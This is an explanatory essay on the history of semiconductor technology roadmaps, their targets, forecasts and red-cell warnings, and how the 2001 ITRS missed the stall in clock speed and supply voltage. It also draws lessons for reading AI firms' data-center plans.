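# Technology roadmaps as warnings of stalled progress: the semiconductor record and the plans of AI firms

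## What a technology roadmap is and what counts as a stall

A technology roadmap is a published year-by-year schedule of the technical values that an industry or firm expects or intends to reach. From 1992 to 2016, computer chip makers jointly published a series of roadmaps, first within the United States and later internationally, each looking about 15 years ahead. Their tables gave figures for how small a chip's parts would have to be, how fast the chip would run, how much power it would draw and what it would cost. Many of the years in those tables have now passed, so the series offers a way to check whether people close to a technology can tell when a long trend is about to stop. The same question now arises for AI firms and their suppliers, who publish their own schedules for chips, factories, data centers and power plants.

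### Chip terms

A chip is a piece of silicon carrying a very large number of transistors, which are electrically controlled switches. Each transistor has a small electrode, called the gate, over the path between two contacts, and the voltage on the gate controls whether current flows between them. Gate length is measured in the direction of the current, in nanometers (millionths of a millimeter). A shorter gate generally makes a faster switch.

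Half-pitch measures how finely a factory can draw patterns. Chips contain long runs of parallel lines, and the half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. Half-pitch and gate length can differ a good deal within a single generation. For 2001, the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (2001) lists a half-pitch of 130 nanometers for DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, and a gate length of 65 nanometers for microprocessors.

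A node is the label for a manufacturing generation. In 2001 the label still came from the DRAM half-pitch, so that year's generation was the 130-nanometer node. The labels later stopped matching the measurements, and today they are mostly just names. When Intel moved to its 22-nanometer node in 2011, the gates were 26 nanometers long and the half-pitch was 40 nanometers, according to *The Node Is Nonsense*.

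Two more quantities, clock frequency and supply voltage, largely determine how hot a chip gets. A processor works in steps, and its clock frequency is the number of steps it takes per second, which is three billion for a 3-gigahertz processor. The supply voltage is the voltage that feeds the transistors. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains that the energy a circuit uses each time it switches is proportional to the square of the supply voltage. A 30% cut in voltage therefore roughly halves that energy. A higher clock frequency means more switching per second, so power rises in proportion.

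### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore put the interval at about a year and projected 65,000 components per chip by 1975. In 1975 he predicted that the interval would lengthen to two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

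The roadmaps used a third version of Moore's law. The 1994 edition assumed a fourfold increase every three years, which is a doubling every 18 months. Over a 15-year table, an 18-month doubling multiplies the count by about 1,000 and a two-year doubling by about 180, so any claim that Moore's law has held or failed needs to specify the version.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) showed in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* that if a transistor's dimensions and voltages shrink by the same factor, it switches faster and its power falls in proportion to its area. Under this rule, called Dennard scaling, power per square millimeter, and therefore heat, stays constant as designers fit more of these smaller transistors into the same area.

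With the typical shrink factor of 1.4 per generation, twice as many transistors fit in the same area (1.4 squared), and each can switch 1.4 times as often. Each switching event uses 1.4 cubed, or about 2.7, times less energy. These changes cancel, so power per unit area stays the same. This requires lowering the supply voltage every generation. Dennard and colleagues also found that one property, how sharply the current falls as the transistor turns off, did not scale with the rest.

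### The succession of roadmaps

The shared roadmap grew out of planning by American chip makers. Spencer and Seidel's *International Technology Roadmaps* traces it to workshops in 1987 and 1988 for SEMATECH, the industry's research consortium, and to a 1991 workshop on reaching a one-gigabit memory chip by 2000. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade body, then took over, with Gordon Moore chairing its technology committee. In November 1992, about 200 people met in Texas for three days to agree on what five successive chip generations would need through 2007. Their work became the first edition of the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS). Two more editions followed in 1994 and 1997.

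In April 1998 the association invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join. Together they revised the 1997 tables that year and produced the first full edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) in 1999. The last ITRS looked ahead to 2030. It is dated 2015 but was released on 8 July 2016, according to Lobner's *2015 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) and Moore's Law*, which is why accounts differ on when the series ended.

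The engineering society IEEE continued the work as the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS). IEEE's *IRDS™ Roadmap* lists editions from a set of white papers in 2016 to an update in 2025. The IRDS does not seem to have replaced the ITRS for everyone. *New Roadmap for Microelectronics* (Refai-Ahmed, Zhirnov and colleagues, 2024) describes a void and years of disjointed effort after the ITRS, until a separate American roadmap for chips and their packaging appeared in 2023.

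A long series of roadmaps is useful because successive editions cover the same future years, so a reader can see how the forecasts changed. For 2007, the 1992 and 1994 editions both gave a minimum feature size of 100 nanometers, while the 2001 edition gave a half-pitch of 65 nanometers. For 2010, the figure fell from 70 nanometers in the 1994 edition to 45 in the 2001 edition. The measures and dating rules differ slightly between editions, but the earlier editions were clearly too cautious about feature size. The 2001 ITRS notes that new generations had recently been arriving closer to every two years than every three.

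### Targets, forecasts and commitments

What a wrong number proves depends on what kind of statement it was. Take an invented roadmap, published in 2000, with this row:

| Year of production | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate length (nanometers) | 100 | 70 | 50 | 35 |

If the last entry is read as a target, it means that gates must measure 35 nanometers in 2009 for the trend, a shrink of about 30% every three years, to continue. The authors got the number by extending the trend, so it would be the same even if they doubted the industry would reach it. If gates measure 50 nanometers in 2009, the industry has missed a requirement, but the authors' judgment was not necessarily wrong.

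If we read the same entry as a forecast, it means the authors believe 35 nanometers is the likely value in 2009. A miss then counts against them, and repeated misses in one direction suggest bias.

A commitment comes from a firm that says it will do something itself, such as sell chips with 35-nanometer gates in 2009. The firm's target is more credible because it has some control over the outcome: it can spend more, hire more people or drop other projects. But it also has customers and investors to reassure, which may lead it to set a target that is too optimistic.

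The three kinds of entry differ in whether they show that a trend is about to end. An honest forecaster who expects trouble writes a larger number, say 45 instead of 35, and the row flattens. A target stays at 35 because it states what the trend requires, so any warning has to appear elsewhere. The ITRS gave one by coloring a cell red where nobody knew of a manufacturable solution. A firm that doubts it can meet a commitment may move the date, redefine the product or stop mentioning the commitment. A smooth row of numbers is therefore some evidence of continued progress if the numbers are forecasts, but almost none if they are targets.

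The actual roadmaps mixed the first two kinds. The introduction to the 2001 ITRS presents the tables as a challenge to work out what the industry would need to stay on Moore's law. It also calls the entries "current best estimates" of when technologies would arrive, and warns that treating any number as certain would be a serious mistake. The 1994 edition leaned toward targets. Spencer and Seidel report that many experts doubted Moore's law could hold for another 15 years, but the participants could not agree on any rule for slowing it down, so the organizers built the tables on the assumption that it would continue. By contrast, the IRDS charter, which its chairman presents in Gargini (2025), *IRDS Industry Cooperation Update*, describes the roadmap as "a set of predictions", although it also lists needs and challenges among its goals.

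The record is harder to score because the entries were both targets and best estimates. It would be unfair to count every miss as a failed prediction, but the fact that a number was a target doesn't excuse every miss.

### Stalls, slips and four outcomes

A stall is a lasting fall in a trend's growth rate, to near zero or to far below its earlier level. A slip is the amount of time by which a dated milestone is missed, whether or not the trend continues.

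Suppose the 35-nanometer gates in the invented row arrive in 2011 instead of 2009, a slip of two years. If the next step, 25 nanometers, arrives in 2014 instead of 2012, the slip is still two years and progress has kept its old pace. If gates are still at 34 nanometers in 2018, the trend has stalled. In a middle case, each step takes four and a half years instead of three, so the slip grows by a year and a half every time and progress runs at two-thirds of its former speed. In 2010, with 35 nanometers a year overdue, an observer could not yet tell these cases apart.

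"Far below" has no exact threshold, so some cases are a matter of judgment. In 1975 Moore cut his forecast for growth in components per chip from 100% a year to about 41%. That is a large slowdown but hardly a stall, because the count would still double every two years.

A claim that progress has stalled also needs to name the trend, since one trend can stop while a related one continues. *Computing Beyond Moore's Law* dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2004, but the growth in components that Moore described went on. In 2010, a person could have argued either that chip progress had stalled or that it had not, depending on which of these trends they meant.

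With a trend and a threshold fixed, there are four outcomes worth telling apart when comparing a roadmap with what happened:

| Outcome | What the roadmap showed | What the trend did |
|---|---|---|
| Stall foreseen | A warning, or flattening figures, in editions published beforehand | Stalled |
| Stall missed | Continued progress, with no warning; later editions admit the change | Stalled |
| Stall masked | Continued progress, even after the stall had begun | Stalled |
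| False alarm | A warning | Continued |

A stall is missed when a roadmap fails to predict it but a later edition reports it. If gates stick at 50 nanometers and the next edition shows them at 50, readers can see that the earlier forecast was wrong. A stall is masked when the published figures continue to hide it. Firms might sell a "35-nanometer" generation whose gates actually measure 50, or each new edition might start from the latest disappointing measurement and project the old rate of improvement from there, so that the near-term forecast always looks healthy. A masked stall is the worst case for outsiders, who may rely on the published figures and have few ways to check them.

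A fair assessment also has to count false alarms, because a roadmap that warned of every barrier every year would predict every stall but be useless. But a warning can be sound even if the trend continues. The red cells in the ITRS marked where progress might end without breakthroughs, and were published partly to direct research at the problem. If the breakthrough then came, the warning was not a false alarm. The assessment therefore has to distinguish real barriers that were overcome from barriers that never existed.

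### Why the plans of AI firms raise the same question

Much of the growth in AI computing depends on physical infrastructure with long lead times, which firms announce years ahead. Some of these plans are behind schedule. Up to half of the data-center capacity due in 2026 could be late (Patrizio, 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed*). Lateness by itself is a slip rather than a stall, so this figure alone does not show that growth in AI computing is about to stall. The semiconductor case shows why slips and stalls need to be separated.

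Announced capacity is the data-center power that a firm says it will have, as distinct from what is under construction or operating. A shortfall against it is also weak evidence of a stall. EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026) implies that most of the American total may never be built. In Texas, requests for grid connections exceed five times the state's existing electricity supply, but some applicants are weighing several sites, so the total probably counts some projects more than once. If firms announced new capacity equal to three times what already existed and built only 35% of it, they would still double what they had.

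Unlike the chip roadmaps, most of these plans are commitments by single firms, which choose their own definitions, and no industry committee marks the entries that nobody yet knows how to deliver. A firm raising money for a data center also has little reason to publish a warning about it. A lack of warnings in these plans is therefore weaker evidence that there are no obstacles than a table without red cells would have been in the ITRS.

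## How the semiconductor roadmap set its numbers and warnings

The 2001 edition of the ITRS gave a half-pitch of 65 nanometers for 2007, a figure that goes back to an assumption about cost. According to its executive summary, every edition since 1992 had started from the premise that the industry would keep shrinking chip components, and that this would keep cutting the cost per function by about 25% a year. A function is a basic unit, such as one stored bit or one transistor. At that rate, a function costs 42% as much after three years and about one seventy-fifth as much after 15. The premise also included growth in the chip market of about 17% a year.

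### From a cost trend to the headline tables

The International Roadmap Committee, which had two to four members from each of the five sponsoring regions, drew up the roadmap's main tables, called the Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics. They covered half-pitch, gate length, chip size, transistor counts, clock frequency, voltage, power and cost for every year to 2007, and then for 2010, 2013 and 2016. A date in the tables meant the year in which two companies would reach 10,000 parts a month. The tables therefore described the leading companies, and many others adopted each generation later.

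The values in the half-pitch row start at 350 nanometers in 1995 and follow a rule of halving every two generations, so each value is about 0.71 times the last. After five generations, the rule gives 61.9 nanometers, which the table rounds to 65.

The rule gives the sizes but not the dates. Each generation between 1995 and 2001 had taken two years. The 2001 tables allowed three years for each later one, which put 65 nanometers in 2007 instead of 2005, when it would have come at the two-year pace. Participants knew the three-year assumption was doubtful. Kahng chaired the edition's working group on chip design, and in Kahng's slides, *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002), the line about returning to a three-year pace ends "so we have said before".

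The memory table shows how the half-pitch connects to the cost premise. In the table, density rises from 0.42 billion bits per square centimeter of chip in 2001 to 28.85 billion in 2016, or about 33% a year. If the cost per square centimeter stays the same, the cost per bit falls by about 25% a year, which matches the premise. This trend depended on a more compact memory cell design as well as on smaller features. Shrinking the features fits a little over 30 times as many bits into the same area, while the table lists an increase of nearly 70 times. Most of the rest comes from the target for cell area, which falls from eight times the square of the half-pitch to four times.

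In practice the cost of a square centimeter changed over time. The National Academies' *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* records a 2001 talk by Robert Doering of Texas Instruments, the US delegate to the roadmap committee. His projection, based mainly on the 1999 edition, had the cost of silicon area rising slowly and the cost per transistor falling by about 18% a year. He expected the 2001 edition to show a faster fall. Over 15 years, an annual fall of 18% reduces the cost of a transistor to about a twentieth of its original level, while a fall of 25% reduces it to about a seventy-fifth.

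### Who took part

In 2001, 839 experts volunteered for the work: 324 from the United States, 222 from Japan, 161 from Taiwan, 68 from Europe and 64 from Korea. By affiliation, the edition lists 445 people from chip makers, 193 from universities, research institutes and consortia, 185 from suppliers of equipment and materials, and 10 others. (These add up to 833, and the edition does not explain the missing six.)

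The experts belonged to twelve working groups. Eight covered the stages of making a chip, from design through manufacturing to packaging, and four covered matters that affect every stage, such as measurement and safety. Each region sent only one or two representatives to each international group, so each group that wrote a chapter had five to ten regional representatives.

Affiliations varied widely between groups. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2003 Edition Executive Summary* (2003), which counts 936 participants, reports that suppliers made up 58% of the group on chip wiring, 43% of the group on building transistors, and only 8% of the group on experimental devices, where researchers made up 42%. Suppliers probably knew best what their next machines could do, but they also stood to gain if chip makers planned to buy those machines.

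Researchers had an interest too. Kahng writes in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* (2013) that every working group put its own industry and research community first, and that his group's work often included advocacy for research in its field. Government agencies and industry consortia used the roadmap's lists of unsolved problems to decide what to fund. Participants called a requirement with no known solution a "red brick", and Kahng's 2002 slides also define the term as something that requires billions of dollars in research and development. A red cell could therefore be both an honest warning and an argument for a larger budget. This is a reason to expect some false alarms, though it does not show that any particular cell was exaggerated.

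### The top-down incentive

The 2001 ITRS discloses one source of bias in its headline tables, which the committee based partly on the economic strategy of maintaining the historical rate of progress. The tables supplied a "top-down business incentive" to balance the working groups' tendency to become conservative about their own requirements.

People who work on a manufacturing step see its difficulties up close and may prefer a requirement they are sure they can meet. If twelve groups all set such requirements, the roadmap would describe a slower industry, and suppliers and researchers might then plan for one. By fixing the headline values first, the committee made each group start from the values needed to keep up with the trend. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2013) describes the committee as "entirely responsible" for all decisions about the roadmap, which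 by then had 17 working groups.

This makes the headline tables worse forecasts. Even if most of the experts on printing chip patterns had not expected a 65-nanometer half-pitch until 2009, the headline table could still have listed it for 2007, and the experts would have had to express their doubts in the colors or the text of their chapter.

The tables were not always too optimistic. Chip makers competed to reach the headline values ahead of schedule, which quickly made many of those values obsolete, according to the 2001 edition. But the roadmap could also keep a number rising after the real trend had weakened. Kahng recalls that the 2007 model kept clock frequency growing by 8% a year, although it was visibly flattening in real products, because participants felt that a flat line would stall innovation elsewhere. Since the tables could err in either direction, a reader can't correct them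 by reducing every value by the same percentage.

### How one change moved a whole table

Each working group turned the headline values into detailed requirements for its own field. The chapter on building transistors, *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Front End Processes* (2001), gives the formulas. One example is junction depth, or how far certain added impurities extend into the silicon beside the gate. The group set it at 0.55 times the gate length, plus or minus about 25%. For a 37-nanometer gate, that is about 20 nanometers, and the table shows a range of 15 to 25.

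Another formula limits random variation in gate length to 10% (measured as three standard deviations). The group assigned two-thirds of the variance to lithography, which prints the pattern, and the rest to etching, which cuts it. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so lithography's limit is about 82% of the total limit (the square root of two-thirds). For the 37-nanometer gate, the table gives limits of 3.75 nanometers in total and 3.06 for lithography.

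The 2001 edition calls the headline row behind such a formula its driver. If the committee moved a driver row a year earlier, every row that depended on it would move by default too, giving the working groups a first draft of their new tables. Here is what would happen to three rows if the committee moved gate length forward by one year (all values in nanometers):

| Requirement | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
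|---|---|---|---|
| Gate length, as published | 37 | 32 | 28 |
| Gate length, moved a year earlier | 32 | 28 | 25 |
| Junction depth, as published | 15–25 | 13–22 | 12–19 |
| Junction depth, moved a year earlier | 13–22 | 12–19 | 10–17 |
| Lithography error allowed, as published | 3.06 | 2.57 | 2.29 |
| Lithography error allowed, moved a year earlier | 2.57 | 2.29 | 2.04 |

These values can change even if nobody has learned anything new about junctions or lithography. Rows with a different driver, such as the insulator thickness in memory chips, would stay the same.

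The links kept the chapters consistent and let readers trace each assumption, but they also make agreement between rows weak evidence. The table has more than 40 rows, and many are fixed multiples of gate length. If those rows all show steady progress to 2007, they largely reflect one judgment about gate length.

A formula could move a requirement to an earlier year without making the solution available any sooner. The 1999 edition called for a new insulating material under the gate once gates became shorter than 65 nanometers, which it projected for 2005. By 2001 the industry expected to reach 65 nanometers that year. The requirement now fell four years earlier, but the working group still doubted that the new material would enter production before 2005. It expected chip makers to use an improved version of the old material in the meantime and accept more leakage.

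### White, yellow and red

The tables had yellow and white cells as well as red ones. Yellow meant that engineers knew a manufacturable solution, and white meant that they were already optimizing one.

Some groups turned these definitions into tests. To color the row for leakage through the gate's insulating layer, the transistor group simulated how much current would pass through it. If ordinary silicon dioxide met the limit, the cell was white. If meeting the limit required silicon dioxide with added nitrogen, which the group expected to leak about 100 times less, the cell was yellow. If only a new material could meet it, the cell was red. This rule is clear, and an outsider could check it. However, the group notes that its simulations covered the best case, with the least leakage, so some of the colors may have been too optimistic.

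The rule for the thickness of the same layer was looser. A cell was red if any one of the requirements for leakage, uniformity and reliability had no known solution. But the group could use yellow instead if somebody was still pursuing a solution, although yellow officially meant that a solution was known. So yellow cells in the same table could stand for different levels of confidence.

The color code could have carried more information, as it did in the tables for silicon wafers. Each cell there had three color markings, which showed whether wafer suppliers could meet the value, how much it mattered to chip makers, and whether anyone had the tools to measure it. The scale for importance ran from "maintenance" to "showstopper". With these markings, readers could tell an unsolved problem that would halt production from one that would only reduce the margin for error.

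The color legend also had no separate category for a solution that would work but cost too much. Doering thought it entirely likely that manufacturing costs would outgrow the benefits and end progress on the standard chip technology before engineers ran out of ways to improve it. The 2001 edition says that most people in the industry found it hard to imagine affording another 15 years of rising factory and equipment costs. Progress could begin to stall for this reason while many cells were still white or yellow.

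### Two kinds of red

The 2001 ITRS divides red values into two categories. In the first, the experts agreed that the industry would eventually reach the value, perhaps late, but had little confidence in any solution proposed so far. In the second, they agreed that the industry would never reach it, for example because a work-around might make the value irrelevant or because progress might really end.

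These categories cover three different futures. Suppose the invented roadmap in the previous section had a red cell for 35-nanometer gates in 2009. The experts might expect such gates in 2011, which would be a slip. They might expect designers to find another way to make chips faster, in which case speed would keep improving even if gates stopped shrinking. Or they might expect both trends to stop, which would be a stall. A reader couldn't tell these cases apart, because each would appear as the number 35 in a red cell.

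The tables used only one shade of red, so they did not show which category a value belonged to. The edition suggests that a conservative reader might treat the values that nobody expected to reach as "off" the roadmap, but that reader could not tell from the tables which values those were. Red was also common. According to the foreword, in most cases red areas began within five years of publication, so the color did little to identify which trend was in danger.

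Using two shades of red, one for hard problems and one for final limits, would have led to some wrong labels, because experts often could not tell the two apart. Doering recalled that when he joined Texas Instruments, features measured about two microns (2,000 nanometers), and engineers predicted that optical lithography would stop working at about one. By 2001, features were down to about a tenth of a micron and the industry was still using optical lithography. But two shades would have recorded what the experts actually expected, and later readers could have checked how often they were right.

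Without this, the main clue is how a cell changes from one edition to the next. The roadmap's organizers hoped that research would turn red cells yellow and then white. A cell that changed this way marked a hard problem that somebody solved. If a cell is still red when its date arrives, the trend may be in trouble, or a work-around may have made the value irrelevant. The 1999 edition warned of a barrier at 100 nanometers, and the 2001 edition moved its date up from 2005 to 2003. Checking that warning requires this kind of follow-up, but the answer comes years later, when it is less useful.

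The 2001 edition warned against treating any number as certain. It also conceded that red may not have served its purpose for some readers, because they tended to see any number as "on the road to sure implementation" whatever its color.

The 2003 ITRS repeats the warning and adds a category for interim solutions, where a work-around would let production start on time and engineers would close the remaining gaps later. It also adds a statement that red numbers are only warnings and that readers should not treat them as targets, so a smooth row of them is no evidence that a trend will continue. The new category separates out some of the milder problems, but red still covers both values that experts expect to reach late and values they never expect to reach.

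### Roadmapping and extrapolation

In his 2013 paper, Kahng describes a tension between roadmapping and extrapolation, which means carrying a historical trend forward. He writes that extrapolating without thinking is like driving by the rear-view mirror and can produce absurd values 15 years out. But a roadmap not calibrated against real data lacks credibility. Kahng thinks meaningful roadmapping also requires suitable measures of progress, an understanding of what products will need, and a comparison of possible solutions across different fields.

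By this standard, the half-pitch row of 2001 was mostly extrapolation, because it combined a halving rule with an assumption about how long each generation would take. The working groups did more of what Kahng calls roadmapping when they asked what each value would require and whether anyone could deliver it. Kahng made a similar point in his 2002 slides, comparing the roadmap to a car whose two drivers, microprocessors and memory, had looked mostly in the mirror, with Moore's law as their destination. He also listed "requirement" versus "prediction" among the roadmap's unresolved tensions.

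One table in those slides lists projections and requirements separately. For the main chip of a handheld computer, projected peak power rises from 0.1 watts in 2001 to 31.4 watts in 2016, while the power it would be allowed to use stays at 0.1 watts. The table shows that designers would have to cut power roughly 300-fold. If the headline tables had also listed the values the trend required beside those the experts expected, readers could have judged the risk of a stall for themselves.

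Kahng's 2013 paper also shows how a model can stop matching real products. In 2009 his group assumed that server processors would keep a constant area of 260 square millimeters, but by 2012 and 2013 recent ones had grown to about 530. The model's transistor counts were still accurate, so checking only those would not have revealed the error in area. The model had left out parts such as memory controllers and graphics processors, which were taking up more and more space.

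Comparing fields matters because one group can sometimes solve another's problem. Slow wiring, for example, might be fixed with new metals or insulators, more precise manufacturing, better design software or a different chip layout. Kahng calls such problems "shared red bricks" and argues that the industry should decide together where research money would do the most good. A red cell in one chapter is therefore only weak evidence of a stall until the reader has checked whether there is a way around it in another chapter.

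Calibrating the roadmap also required data that firms were often unwilling to share. Kahng reports that by 2013 some of the roadmap's core material came from university students, who were "predicting" designs and modeling transistors that companies had already developed.

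## Clock speed and supply voltage, the stall the tables missed

The 2001 edition put the clock frequency of the fastest processors at 1.7 gigahertz (GHz) in 2001 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. Desktop processors in 2016 ran at about 4 GHz. Chip makers kept fitting more transistors onto chips throughout those years, so a general halt in the industry can't explain the miss. The same edition contained most of the information a reader would have needed to doubt the 28.8 GHz figure.

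### The clock forecast and real processors

The projections below come from the headline tables in ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001). Each shipped figure is the highest base clock, the speed a maker specifies for sustained work rather than short bursts, of any Intel desktop processor released by the end of that year. Intel sold these chips in very large numbers, so they fit what the roadmap means by volume production. Using the highest clock to date favors the roadmap, because the figure doesn't drop when Intel later switches to designs with slower clocks.

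| Year | Projected in 2001 (GHz) | Shipped (GHz) | Projected ÷ shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.84 |
| 2004 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.05 |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 4.0 | 7.2 |

Comparing the projection with faster processors would shrink the error but not remove it. IBM's mainframe processors reached 5.5 GHz in 2012, and the projection for 2016 was about five times that.

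The projected clock speed grows 17-fold in 15 years, or about 21% a year. Clock speeds in shipped chips grew by about 24% a year from 2001 to 2004, then stalled, growing by less than half a percent a year until 2016.

At the end of 2004, the table was still within about 5% of the truth, just as the trend was ending. Its accuracy meant very little, because over three years almost any method that extended the 1990s trend would have come close, whether or not its author understood what was driving the trend. The result showed that the trend had not broken yet, but gave no information about whether it was about to.

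### Where the clock numbers came from

A processor's pipeline divides work into stages, like an assembly line, and each stage passes its result to the next at every tick of the clock. The time between ticks has to be long enough for the slowest stage to finish, so designers can raise the clock frequency by using faster transistors or by splitting the work into shorter stages.

ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), the chapter that models typical chips, measures the length of a stage in gate delays. One gate delay is the time a very simple circuit takes to switch while driving four copies of itself. For 2001, the model gives a stage 26 gate delays of about 23 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) each. The clock therefore ticks every 593 picoseconds, or at 1.7 GHz. For 2016, the model gives a stage 16 gate delays of about 2.2 picoseconds each, or roughly 28 GHz. The published figure is 28.8 GHz,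 and the difference comes from rounding.

Clock frequency had historically doubled with each generation of chips. According to the chapter, faster transistors supplied a factor of about 1.4 and shorter stages supplied the other 1.4. The design group expected the second source to run out, for three reasons:

- Circuits cannot produce a clean clock pulse if the ticks are less than six to eight gate delays apart.
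- Each stage needs a storage circuit to hold its result, which costs two or three gate delays however little work the stage does. (A faster type costs 1 to 1.5.)
- Some basic operations, such as adding two 64-bit numbers or fetching data from the nearest memory, make 14 to 16 gate delays a practical minimum.

The group therefore fixed the stage length at 16 gate delays from the 90-nanometer generation onward. After that, clock speeds would rise only as fast as transistors improved, unless somebody found a new kind of circuit or processor design. Projected clock speeds in the table grow by about 32% a year from 2001 to 2005, while the stages are still getting shorter, and by about 17% a year from 2007 to 2016.

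So the roadmap correctly predicted part of the slowdown. Shorter stages account for a factor of only 1.6 in the projected 17-fold rise, and faster transistors for the other factor of ten. The big error was to assume that chip makers could keep turning faster transistors into faster clocks.

### Why heat set the limit

The 2001 edition estimates a chip's power with a standard formula:

P = αCV²f + I<sub>off</sub>V

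The first term is switching power. C is the capacitance, a measure of the charge the circuits must move to switch, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. The activity factor α is the share of the circuits that switch in a typical clock cycle, which the edition sets at 10% for the logic in its handheld chip. The second term is leakage power, the supply voltage multiplied by I<sub>off</sub>, the current that flows through transistors when they are supposed to be off.

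Dennard scaling keeps heat per unit area constant only if each generation cuts the voltage to 0.7 times its previous value and raises the clock by no more than a factor of 1.4. According to the same chapter, the industry had instead been cutting voltage to only 0.85 times its previous value and doubling the clock each generation. The capacitance in a given area also rises by a factor of about 1.4 per generation, because there are twice as many transistors and each has 0.7 times the capacitance. Multiplying 1.4 by 0.72 (0.85 squared) and by 2 gives about 2, so switching heat per unit area would double every generation. Chip makers could tolerate this while chips ran cool, but a fan and an affordable package can remove only a limited amount of heat, which the chapter put at 50 watts per square centimeter by the end of the roadmap.

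The clock forecast therefore depended heavily on the voltage forecast. For the same capacitance and activity, switching power would rise 17-fold if clocks rose 17-fold with no change in voltage. If voltage also fell from 1.1 to 0.4 volts, as the 2001 tables projected, switching power would rise only 2.3-fold.

### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes the threshold voltage. Its speed depends largely on how far the supply voltage exceeds that threshold. In 2001 the projected supply was 1.1 volts and the threshold 0.19, a margin of 0.91 volts. With a supply of 0.4 volts and the same threshold, the margin would be only 0.21. The 2001 edition projected that the threshold would fall too, to 0.003 volts in 2016, so that transistors would stay fast.

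With a threshold that close to zero, the transistor never properly turns off. Dennard and colleagues found in 1974 that the turn-off does not get sharper as transistors shrink. In the 2001 tables, the threshold falls by 0.187 volts while leakage per micrometer of transistor width rises from 0.01 microamps to 10, a factor of 1,000, or about tenfold for every 0.062-volt drop in the threshold.

The edition projects 8.8 billion transistors for a large processor in 2016. If each is a tenth of a micrometer wide and half of them are off at any moment, then by a rough calculation leakage alone would use about 1,800 watts, while the limit in the headline table is 288 watts for the whole chip. The same calculation for 2001, with 276 million transistors that are six times as wide, gives about 1 watt.

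Designers would not build an entire chip from such leaky transistors, and the edition assumed they would mix several types. It also gave figures for a type that barely leaks, intended for devices that are mostly on standby. In 2016 this type would leak a millionth as much as the fast one but be about 3.6 times slower. It would need a threshold of 0.45 volts and a supply of 0.9 volts, only 0.3 volts below the supply projected for 2001. The tables thus already showed that keeping leakage low limits how far the supply voltage can fall.

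Researchers had understood this trade-off for years. In 1995, Davari, Dennard and Shahidi discussed it in guidelines for transistor design up to 2004, and expected it to stay fairly manageable until then. Their timing looks very good in hindsight.

### The voltage forecast

The voltage in the 2001 row falls by about 6.5% a year. The table below compares that row with the one in ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005). Both rows are for high-performance processors.

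| Year | Projected in 2001 (volts) | Projected in 2005 (volts) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2007 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 2010 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2013 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2016 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Actual voltages are harder to tabulate than clock speeds, because modern processors constantly adjust their voltage and two chips of the same model can need different voltages. As a rough guide, desktop processors from the mid-2000s onward used about 1.2 volts at full speed. On that basis, the 2001 projection was too low by a factor of 1.7 in 2007, 2 in 2010, 2.4 in 2013 and 3 in 2016.

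Unlike the clock row, the voltage row was wrong almost from the start. The 2001 edition gives 1.0 volts for 2002, but the Pentium 4 ran at about 1.5 volts when Intel moved it to its 130-nanometer generation in January of that year. A reader who checked only the clock row in 2004 would have been reassured. The voltage row would have been a better one to check, because the clock forecast relied on it.

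Revisions to the roadmap did correct this row, though slowly. The 1999 edition had set a target of 0.3 volts by 2014. The 2001 edition moved the lowest value to 0.4 volts in 2016, and the 2005 edition still had high-performance processors at 0.7 volts in 2020. Each revision pushed low voltages further into the future, as a reader would expect if the trend was ending.

### The warnings in the 2001 text

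The text of the 2001 edition was much more pessimistic than its clock table. According to the *System Drivers* chapter, processors built with existing design methods would exceed the power limits of their packages more than 20-fold by 2016. ITRS's *Design* (2001), the chapter on design methods, gives the excess as 25-fold. It adds that below 65 nanometers, a generation the edition expected in 2007, processors would hit "fundamental walls of performance, power consumption and heat dissipation", and it calls for a radical rethinking of high-performance systems.

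If a chip would use 25 times as much power as its package can handle, only about 4% of it can run at full speed at once, and even that assumes designers can cut off the leakage in the rest. The ITRS didn't give that figure, but it made a similar point, that without better power management, processors would need less logic or would have to use it less. For a handheld chip limited to a tenth of a watt, it projected that memory, which uses less power than logic, would take up nearly all of the area by 2016.

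The paper also predicted that the industry would instead build processors with several cores, each a complete processing unit, and double the number of cores with every generation. A footnote explains the advantage. Two cores running at half the clock frequency and half the voltage can do as much work as one core at full speed. Each uses an eighth of the switching power (a quarter from the voltage squared and a half from the clock), so the pair uses a quarter. The footnote assumes that the work can be divided evenly between the cores, which is often difficult. Another footnote predicts that marketing will have to shift from clock frequency to total work done.

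This was good forecasting, and it makes the clock table harder to explain. The same design group was responsible for the models of both clock frequency and power, yet it published a clock frequency that its own power model could not support. It called the difference a "power management gap" for designers to close.

The projections were also partly circular. The *System Drivers* chapter says that the roadmap's past clock trends had been interpreted as requirements for transistor speed, and that these requirements led to large leakage currents. The clock model then used the resulting transistor speeds to project future clocks, so rapid growth in one table supported rapid growth in the other. The leakage also made the power problem worse.

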